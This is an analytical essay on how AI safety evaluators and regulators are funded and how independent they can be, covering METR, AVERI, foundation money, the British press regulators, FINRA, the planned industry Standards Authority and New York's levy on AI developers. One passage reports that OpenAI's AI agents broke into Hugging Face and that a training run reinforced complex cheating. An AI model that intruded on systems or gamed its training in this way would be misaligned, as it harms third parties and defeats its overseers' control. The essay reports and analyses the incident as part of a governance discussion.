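Some nonprofits try to avoid this dependence by relying on donations. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments without taking money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its many listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and staff of the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

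METR's rule on gifts from AI lab employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to such gifts if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Turning away donors makes hiring harder, she explained, because METR needs researchers who might otherwise work at AI companies, where salaries were "skyrocketing".

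The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts gifts from their other employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. This is plausible, since an engineer who gives money to an auditor may disagree with the company's management. Barring such people would also exclude some of those who best understand the problem. But many employees own shares in the company, so even those who disagree with it have less to give when its value falls.

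AVERI is also small and has little money in reserve. At its launch in January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff for two years. At the planned rate of $6.5 million a year, that money would last about 14 months, or perhaps twice as long with the seven people it had at the time. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the funding. That helps limit any one donor's influence, but losing a donor that gives 40% would still mean heavy layoffs. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI products and writes standards that audits could check, so it stands to gain if audits become common. For now, its business interests fit AVERI's mission, and the two would conflict only if AVERI concluded that those standards were poor.

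Both organisations accept free use of AI models. METR calls its supply of free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models, "significant". AVERI takes credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Free use is worth money, but evaluators also depend on companies for the access they need to test models. Although an evaluator could pay for ordinary access out of its donations, it can't buy access to unreleased models or internal records unless the company agrees.

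In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without payment, using questions that Google couldn't see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google received a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no safety score. The lack of a score isn't damning, because this was a trial of a technique, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model was.

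The other episode began in July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published an outside review by three researchers, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers had agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose during training. That question was important, because OpenAI reported in its own account, released the same day as the review, that a training run had reinforced complex cheating. METR refuses company money, but OpenAI could still limit the review by controlling access.

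Law can remove some of this power. Kahn notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. An evaluator with a legal right to test a model has less reason to fear losing access after a harsh report, although much will depend on what counts as adequate access.

Staff can have conflicts of interest even when their employer has none, since people who leave an AI company may keep its shares. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts and discloses in its assessments any that remain. Apollo Research, which does charge the firms it evaluates, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Recusal is the stronger safeguard, but it will weaken evaluations most in a small field, where the person with shares may also understand the system best.

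### Donors who own AI shares

Foundation money looked like a clean alternative to company money when it came from older fortunes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. In an interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna said that other donors provided more than $200 million of its giving in 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts that year's total at over $1 billion, so the other donors' share was perhaps a fifth.

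That mix may soon change. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, used her assumption that donors would spend 10% of assets a year to calculate annual giving of roughly $40 billion. Smith (2026) published the figure in September in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The estimate depends on both companies listing as planned and on donors spending at that pace, and Berger said there was "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient.

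The $40 billion covers every charitable cause, and AI oversight would be a small part of it. Fortune (2026) describes AI workers giving millions to help farm animals, and cites a separate estimate of about $300 billion in new giving over several years. But oversight costs little by comparison. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI later brought in to help analyse the Hugging Face breach. One year of the projected giving is about a thousand times that grant. Berger said the kind of safety infrastructure Redwood provides "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

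The source of the money is therefore a bigger worry than the amount. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Suppose a foundation holds 80% of its assets in AI shares and gives away 10% of its assets each year. If those shares lose half their value, its assets fall by 40%, and a programme's $100 million grant would shrink to about $60 million. A serious accident could frighten investors and so reduce an overseer's income just when the public most wants it to investigate.

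An evaluator could also face a more direct conflict if its donors own shares in a company and its report might lower their value. But a single technical report probably moves a share price very little, and a donor who has already given the shares away has less to lose. Stan's claim also goes further than the evidence so far supports, because most of Coefficient's money to date came from a Facebook fortune. A stock market listing may even weaken the link, since it lets donors and foundations sell their shares and hold other assets, though they remain exposed until they sell.

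Rules like METR's were not designed for donations made through intermediaries. METR refuses gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers, but it accepts grants from pooled funds, which combine many people's donations and choose the recipients. An Anthropic employee who gives to such a fund hasn't directed anything to METR, so the gift seems to fall outside the rule. The fund managers provide some insulation, because the employee can't threaten to withdraw a grant that somebody else chose. But if a large share of a fund's donors work at two companies, its managers will know what those donors care about.

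The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then valued at roughly $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It works on "AI resilience", an area where Coefficient also makes grants. The foundation could afford to endow almost any oversight body, but most of its wealth is its stake in an AI company it controls. A body that took its money to oversee OpenAI would relate to its funder much as the Oversight Board relates to Meta.

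A foundation's firm views about risk can be useful. Berger describes philanthropy as suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, meaning those with a strong ethical case but too little support to win a vote. This is a good reason to fund neglected research, and it helps explain why Coefficient supported AI safety a decade before the subject was popular. The argument applies less well to public oversight, where people may reasonably ask who chose the risks under study. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* raises the more practical objection that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support independent assessment at scale, and proposes that companies pay into a common fund. The new wealth might make philanthropy large enough but would probably make it even less predictable.

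### One family's money: the press regulator Impress

The British press regulator Impress shows what can happen when one donor with known opinions pays for an overseer. After the phone-hacking scandal, in which journalists listened to people's voicemail, a royal charter created the Press Recognition Panel to certify independent press regulators, which newspapers could join voluntarily. In October 2016 Impress became the first regulator the panel approved.

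Most of Impress's money came from the family of Max Mosley, a former head of world motor sport. Mosley won a privacy case against the *News of the World* in 2008 and then campaigned for stricter press regulation. A family charity gave the money to a second charity, the Independent Press Regulation Trust, which promised Impress £3.8 million over four years. Newspapers objected that a man with a grievance against the tabloids was paying for their would-be regulator.

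The safeguards were similar to those a careful AI donor might use. The second charity passed the family's money to Impress and committed it several years in advance, so that the donor couldn't respond to a ruling by cutting the next payment. The panel approved Impress with these arrangements in place. The News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, challenged the approval, but the High Court rejected the challenge in October 2017.

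Even after the official approval, most national newspapers stayed with the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which publishers fund, or handled complaints themselves. Mosley's money can't be the whole explanation, because many publishers objected to any regulator that needed approval under a royal charter. But the money gave them an argument that was easy to explain to readers and that no clause in a funding agreement could answer.

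Because the large papers were not members, Impress's record is also little evidence of how independent it was. The obvious suspicion was that Impress would be too hard on the tabloids that Mosley disliked. But its members were mostly small and local publishers, so it rarely had to judge a paper in which its donor had any interest.

AI evaluators that depend on philanthropy can be attacked in the same way. Smith notes that people in the industry who think fears about AI are overblown have targeted Coefficient for its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can cite the evaluator's donors to cast doubt on them, and where oversight is voluntary, it can also decline to take part.

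## What happens when AI companies fund an overseer through membership dues?

Most of the newspapers that stayed away from Impress belonged to a rival regulator that they funded through membership dues. An industry can fund an overseer this way without finding a donor or waiting for a legislature. How independent the overseer can be depends largely on what a firm loses if it stops paying. A newspaper can leave its regulator and keep printing, but a brokerage that leaves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, generally has to stop dealing with the public.

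So far, AI companies have paid only dues they can stop paying. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body with many of FINRA's features, but without a legal requirement to join like the one for brokers.

### Dues a firm can stop paying

In January 2011 the publisher Northern & Shell stopped paying towards the Press Complaints Commission, which then handled complaints about British newspapers. The Commission could no longer take complaints against the company's titles, among them the *Daily Express* and the *Daily Star*. Other publishers kept paying and the Commission survived, but it could not make Northern & Shell rejoin. Lord Justice Leveson, who led the inquiry that followed the phone-hacking scandal, concluded in 2012 that the Commission had never really been a regulator.

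The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) replaced the Press Complaints Commission in 2014. Publishers now sign contracts, which makes it harder to leave over a single ruling, and IPSO can order corrections and fine a member up to £1 million for serious and systemic failings. The Regulatory Funding Company, whose directors come from the publishers, collects the dues, agrees IPSO's budget and has a say in changes to IPSO's rules. Most members of IPSO's own board come from outside the industry, so the publishers have influence mainly through the funding company.

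IPSO does rule against its largest funders. In 2016 it found that *The Sun* had misled readers with the headline "Queen backs Brexit", and it made the paper publish the ruling. An external review the same year by Joseph Pilling, a former senior civil servant, judged IPSO largely independent, though IPSO had commissioned and paid for the review. But IPSO fined nobody in its first ten years. Perhaps no paper behaved badly enough. The threshold for a fine is high, and publishers helped set it, which may explain the lack of fines better than any fear IPSO has about its budget.

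The voluntary bodies in AI ask much less of their members. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to write guidance on responsible AI with universities and campaign groups. Companies supplied its early funding, and foundations have since added to it. The founders split the board's seats equally between companies and non-profits, which is more than most industry bodies offer. This gave non-profits such as the digital rights group Access Now a voice in writing the guidance, but no company had to follow it. The Chinese company Baidu left in 2020, which the Partnership attributed to financial pressure. Access Now resigned a few months later and said it had not seen the Partnership change how member companies behaved.

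The Frontier Model Forum gives companies more control, since their representatives make up its board. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats to their models and vulnerabilities in them. A group of competitors may be well suited to this, because firms sometimes tell each other things they wouldn't tell an inspector. The Forum doesn't judge its members' models. The four founders and several philanthropists also started an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million for outside researchers. That one-off sum is slightly less than CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, spends in a year.

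There is no sign that a company ever threatened to leave either body to soften a finding about its products, but neither body makes such findings. A voluntary organisation has to offer terms its future members will accept, so its funders have most of their influence before it opens. Firms that could leave at any time have mostly paid for guidance, research and a place to talk.

### Dues a firm must pay to stay in business

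FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces the rules for its own industry. It operates under the oversight of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress laid the legal basis in 1938, and federal law now requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join. FINRA took its present form in 2007. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 brokers, and it spends more than $1 billion a year, about ninety times CAISI's budget.

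FINRA sets dues by a published schedule, and no firm can negotiate its own bill. Each firm pays a percentage of its gross revenue, at a rate that varies by revenue band, plus an amount for each registered broker and a tiny charge on trades. FINRA files fee changes with the SEC. They normally take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The law requires fees to be reasonable and divided equitably among members.

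FINRA also collects fines. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when the trading app Robinhood paid a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers. An overseer that depends on fines has a reason to punish too much, the opposite of the usual worry about industry money. FINRA's stated policy is to leave fines out of its ordinary budget and spend them on capital projects and regulatory work that its board approves.

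FINRA could also operate for a long time on its savings. Its predecessor owned the Nasdaq stock exchange, and the sale left FINRA with a large investment portfolio. The board's policy is to hold at least a year's spending in reserve. For much of the 2010s, FINRA spent more than it collected in fees and drew on this money to cover the difference. It began phasing in higher fees in 2022.

The board consists of the chief executive, ten industry governors and eleven "public governors", who may not have material ties to the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms. This gives the firms that fund the organisation a strong minority on its board and good insight into its plans.

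The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals from firms FINRA punishes and can remove its directors. In 2024 a federal appeals court added to this supervision by barring FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would have ended the firm's business, and the judges doubted that a private body could lawfully do that on its own.

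A single broker therefore has very little financial hold over FINRA. The feared loss in the chance of renewal, Δ*p* in the first section's inequality, is close to zero for any one member, because the firm can't stop paying without closing. The industry as a whole can still influence FINRA by using its board seats, lobbying the SEC, or asking Congress to change the law.

### Is FINRA lenient?

FINRA's harshest critics are investors' advocates and some of its own former staff, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several of their criticisms. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Whistleblowers have alleged that it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement, thinks that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find an occasional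 multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying with the rules.

Bennett's view deserves more weight than most because he knew which cases FINRA brought and how it set the penalties. The size of the fines fits his account. Robinhood, a young company with one main line of business, paid a record fine of about 3% of its revenue for the year. The same fine would be a negligible share of a large bank's revenue.

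Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms. A consultancy that works for litigators may have an interest in finding bad brokers, and the rule lets a firm escape the label once by cutting staff, so the count of zero isn't conclusive. Still, zero is surprising if even half of SLCG's list is right.

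*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public register and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA could bar more of these people. But the study was possible only because FINRA publishes the records, which a fully captured regulator would have good reason to hide.

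A critic who blames membership dues for an overseer's failures would have to show that overseers funded another way do better with similar firms. Bernard Madoff's fraud is the best-known case that both kinds of overseer had a chance to catch. FINRA and its predecessor, both funded by member firms, regulated Madoff's brokerage for decades without finding the scheme. The SEC, a government agency, received detailed warnings about Madoff from 1992 on, but its own inspector general found that it never investigated them competently.

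FINRA may even put in more effort than the SEC. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8% of the investment advisers it supervised alone, while the SEC and FINRA together examined more than half of all brokers. This comparison reflects only resources, because frequent examinations can still be gentle. Compulsory dues seem to have funded a well-staffed regulator that punishes large members rather lightly. The light punishment could be due to the industry's seats on the board, the habit of hiring from the industry, or a more general reluctance to fight large banks, which publicly funded agencies have also shown.

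### From Hassabis's essay to a private authority

AI companies became interested in FINRA after the US government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

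In mid-July Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body similar to FINRA and overseen by the federal government. It would decide which models count as "frontier" using a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Developers of such models would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger required it.

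Hassabis wrote that the money would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to pay for top researchers and large amounts of computing. His essay gives no sum and no formula for dividing it. In the essay, he promised independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. He went further in his interview with Axios, describing a board with an independent majority. The aim was to have the body working before the end of the year.

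Rivals praised the essay but favored different forms of oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Kahn reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed licensing, told people the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

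The Treasury was already working on something similar. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC (republished in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation, which would explain the choice. In a later article, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Gadinis describes the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official instead, so the proposal may have changed over the summer.

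Officials then drafted an executive order to set up a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it within the administration, where it stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since the two men's objections would have given doubtful officials an excuse not to back the order. According to the same summary, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

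The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

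The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of that testing, but some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the job.

The working group's list of possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on science. Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes would be a striking choice because METR refuses money from AI companies, while the Authority would presumably depend on it. Christiano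 would advise an overseer while helping to govern the foundation that controls OpenAI, one of the companies under review.

Less than a week after The Information's report, the White House chose a looser arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets it as a decision to keep self-regulation, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also describes the standards as voluntary. The commitment may create work for the Authority, since somebody has to decide what a competent audit is. It also makes joining less urgent, because companies can now point to an agreement they have already signed.

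The three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so as of early December the target period has only just begun. The September reports on the plan contain no budget or fee schedule, and the companies had not decided who could join or on what terms.

### Why start without Congress?

Speed is the best argument for the Authority. A voluntary body needs no statute, and its founders own the models it would test first. Hassabis expected setting it up to take months. Congress was moving slowly before the November elections, the executive order had failed, and President Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing available under this administration. Someone who wants a tougher regulator could still support the Authority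 as a stopgap.

A second reason for industry funding is that it could pay for expert staff and computing power. People who can test a frontier model earn very high salaries, and large-scale testing takes a lot of computation. If an industry body had six times CAISI's budget, three founding companies would owe $22 million each, a negligible expense for them.

Gadinis also argues from history that AI companies built their own review systems well before any law required them. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. By Gadinis's account, the European Union's AI Act copied almost unchanged what firms were already doing. Companies can't supply an outsider to check that they followed the procedure, and Gadinis thinks a written standard and a corps of auditors would fill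 that gap.

He also doubts that a federal regulator could be independent. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court gave the president power over every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, so the president could dismiss an AI regulator at will. This weakens the case for copying FINRA exactly, because FINRA would be just an industry club without the SEC's supervision, and that supervision is now only as independent as the president allows. A private authority with no federal supervisor would avoid pressure from the White House, but nobody above it could correct a bias towards its members.

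### What the plan lacks

Unlike FINRA, the Authority would by design have no government supervisor, and no law would require anyone to join. In September, it was undecided whether the Authority would have several of FINRA's other features.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to belong | Set by federal law | None at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market | None in law |
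| Government supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Dues | Published formula, which the SEC can suspend | Mostly from industry, no formula | No figures published |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Loss of the US market, once tests are mandatory | Not set out |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry | Independent majority | Names under discussion |
| Reserve | At least a year's spending | Not discussed | No figures published |

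The lack of a supervisor also affects appeals. A developer that the Authority marked down would have to complain to a body that its competitors founded, whereas a broker that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can go to the SEC and then to court.

The Authority would also lack legal protections comparable to FINRA's. American courts have protected some of FINRA's conduct from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it, and they generally bar members from suing FINRA for damages over regulatory decisions. If the Authority's members agreed to delay their models, as Hassabis's framework allows in an emergency, a competitor or a prosecutor might call that an unlawful agreement between rivals. A company with a bad result could also sue, and a cautious board might tone down its reports to avoid a lawsuit, even without pressure from the founders.

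### Who gets to define "frontier"?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes his view that the real dispute is over who writes the guardrails "and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with the founders, so it has a stake in the dispute. But Stigler's theory also predicts that established firms will seek rules that keep rivals out.

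The Authority would have the means to do it, because it would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first round, but the Authority could bring them in once their models became capable enough. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it harder. Some tests could also be harder for open models by their nature. For example, no open model could pass a test that required the developer to be able to withdraw it after release.

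Hassabis answers part of this. The framework would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and put open-source representatives on the board. Hassabis also predicts that developers will want the frontier label for its prestige. The exemption helps small firms that stay small. It helps less for a company about to catch up with the founders, because the rules would start to apply just as it became a threat to them. That is also the kind of competitor the founders have most reason to fear.

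The way the Authority charges its dues could raise or lower this barrier. Suppose it costs $120 million a year to run and has six members. If they split the cost equally, each pays $20 million, which is negligible for Google but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. Charging by revenue, as FINRA does, would fix that. But then the largest two or three companies would supply nearly all the money, and the Authority would depend on them even more. Such concentration is less dangerous at FINRA because membership is compulsory, so its largest payers can't leave.

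Other critics worry about a more ordinary kind of capture, in which an overseer goes easy on its members. Kahn cites Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who thinks self-regulation inevitably creates conflicts of interest. The founders could reply that outside auditors would do the inspecting, but that helps only if the auditors are free to fail a client. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will be tempted to go easy on their clients, as credit-rating agencies are. An independent majority on the board would be a better answer, especially if the founders didn't pick it.

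李 relays a different complaint from a former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who doubted that companies and policymakers solve the problem when they respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation. Richard Olney had advised the railroads to do something similar in 1892. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws a similar lesson from banking in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), arguing that a self-regulatory organisation could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". The founders don't publicly disagree, since all three companies' leaders have called for some form of government role. But legislators may feel less need to act once the Authority exists, whatever its founders intended.

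### When a member can walk out

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares and one of them left, the Authority would lose a third of its income. It would also lose access to that company's unreleased models, which no other member could replace. The threat of leaving would therefore give each company more power over the Authority than the largest American brokerage has over FINRA.

Competition makes leaving more tempting. A review of up to 30 days is a significant delay for a company racing to release a model first, and a member that leaves avoids the delay as well as the dues. The remaining members then have to decide whether to keep accepting a delay that their rival has escaped. A departure might damage the Authority more than Northern & Shell's damaged the Press Complaints Commission, because a newspaper isn't at much of a disadvantage when a competitor stops answering complaints.

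A company that left straight after a bad report would look terrible and would probably face questions from customers, investors and insurers. The founding agreement could also require a departing member to pay two or three more years of dues, so that it couldn't threaten to cut off its funding immediately. This would protect the Authority's income, but not its access to models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads the safety research group LawZero, accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. In his essay, Hassabis promises to move to a mandatory system once the tests work, but he doesn't say who would decide that they do. The companies' current plan also has no government partner to make the tests compulsory.

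Gadinis's example from accounting suggests how a club might become more independent without a new regulator. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it remained a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants separated the board that writes the standards from its funders. Board members now worked full-time, had to leave their firms, and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has had a veto only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

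The comparison with accounting is imperfect because accountants had decades of settled practice to write down, whereas Hassabis expects to revise the AI tests perhaps every quarter, so the people who write them will need to stay much closer to the companies. The accounting club also reformed only because the SEC had something the club wanted. The White House has asked AI companies for little more than a signature, but California may have more leverage. It has begun registering auditors for frontier developers, and Gadinis points out that these auditors still lack a written standard. The state could refuse to accept the Authority's standard until people with no stake in the founding companies control the board.

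## Do compulsory industry levies make a regulator dependent on industry?

From 1 January 2027, New York's Department of Financial Services will charge the largest AI developers a compulsory levy to fund its new AI office. Unlike members of the planned Standards Authority, these developers can't stop paying if they dislike the office's findings.

Companies can still dispute how the regulator divides the bill, and they can lobby the politicians who set its budget. The records of older regulators suggest that a levy makes a regulator dependent on industry mainly when firms can avoid paying it, either because they can move to another regulator or because the levy expires and needs renewing.

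### How New York will bill AI developers

A levy works in four steps. Someone sets the regulator's budget, the law defines who pays, a formula divides the cost, and the regulator collects any unpaid amounts. New York has specified some of these steps in much more detail than others.

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the first budget for New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026. The New York State Senate Democratic Majority's *Staff Analysis of the 2026-27 Executive Budget* (2026) puts it at $21.2 million and lists $7 million for staff. The $21.2 million is nearly twice the budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre. But Hochul also wanted DIGIT to oversee data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information) and to charge them separately for that work. The legislature votes on the budget, so the developers have no formal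 say in how much DIGIT spends.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the levy falls on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a developer can't avoid the levy by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Companies that only build products on another company's model owe nothing (law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

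The formula is the vaguest part. Large frontier developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares by the department", and the money is "to defray the operating expenses" of administering the law, "including all direct and indirect costs". Pro rata means in proportion, but the legislators didn't specify to what. Shares based on revenue, computing power or the number of models would fit the wording, and perhaps an equal split would too. DIGIT can make rules to carry out the law, so it could settle the question itself. Including indirect costs helps DIGIT, because the department can recover DIGIT's share of overheads such as rent, and the state saves little by keeping the office small.

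New York enforces payment mainly by banning large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement "and paying the required share". After a hearing, DIGIT can also order a late payer to pay what it owes. The same passage sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only for missing or false disclosure statements. A company that pays late may therefore lose little beyond the debt itself, unless DIGIT is willing to enforce the ban.

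The department has billed a young industry before. In fiscal year 2023–24, it sent cryptocurrency licence holders four quarterly bills based on the supervising unit's estimated budget and a fifth that adjusted the total to match actual spending, according to Blockworks' *NY Authorities To Collect More Fees From Crypto Companies*. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reports that, under the department's original proposal, firms that didn't pay within 30 days could face late fees or lose their licence. AI developers hold no such licence, which is another reason the ban matters.

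DIGIT is very new. On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who previously ran compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

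### What the duty to pay changes

Write *C* for the office's yearly cost and *x* for whatever measure the department chooses, such as revenue. Each developer then pays

*C* × (its own *x* ÷ the sum of every payer's *x*).

If one developer leaves New York, the others pay more and the office still collects the same total, *C*. For example, if six developers split $21.2 million equally, each pays about $3.5 million. If one leaves, the remaining five pay about $4.2 million each. As with FINRA's compulsory dues, no single company can threaten the office's income.

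The levy does less to stop companies from influencing the budget. If the legislature cuts DIGIT's budget by $3 million, a developer that pays a third of the bill saves $1 million, which a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice. But the same cut might leave DIGIT with nobody qualified to question the company's risk assessments, and that could be worth much more to the company than the fee. Lobbyists who complain about the cost of oversight may therefore object mostly to the oversight itself. Officials who want to resist them can at least reply that taxpayers don't bear the cost.

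Companies could also escape the levy if Congress or a federal court overrode the law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and DWT considers the New York and California laws possible "prime targets". A successful challenge to the whole act would end DIGIT's income along with its powers, so all developers would benefit without any of them having to refuse a bill.

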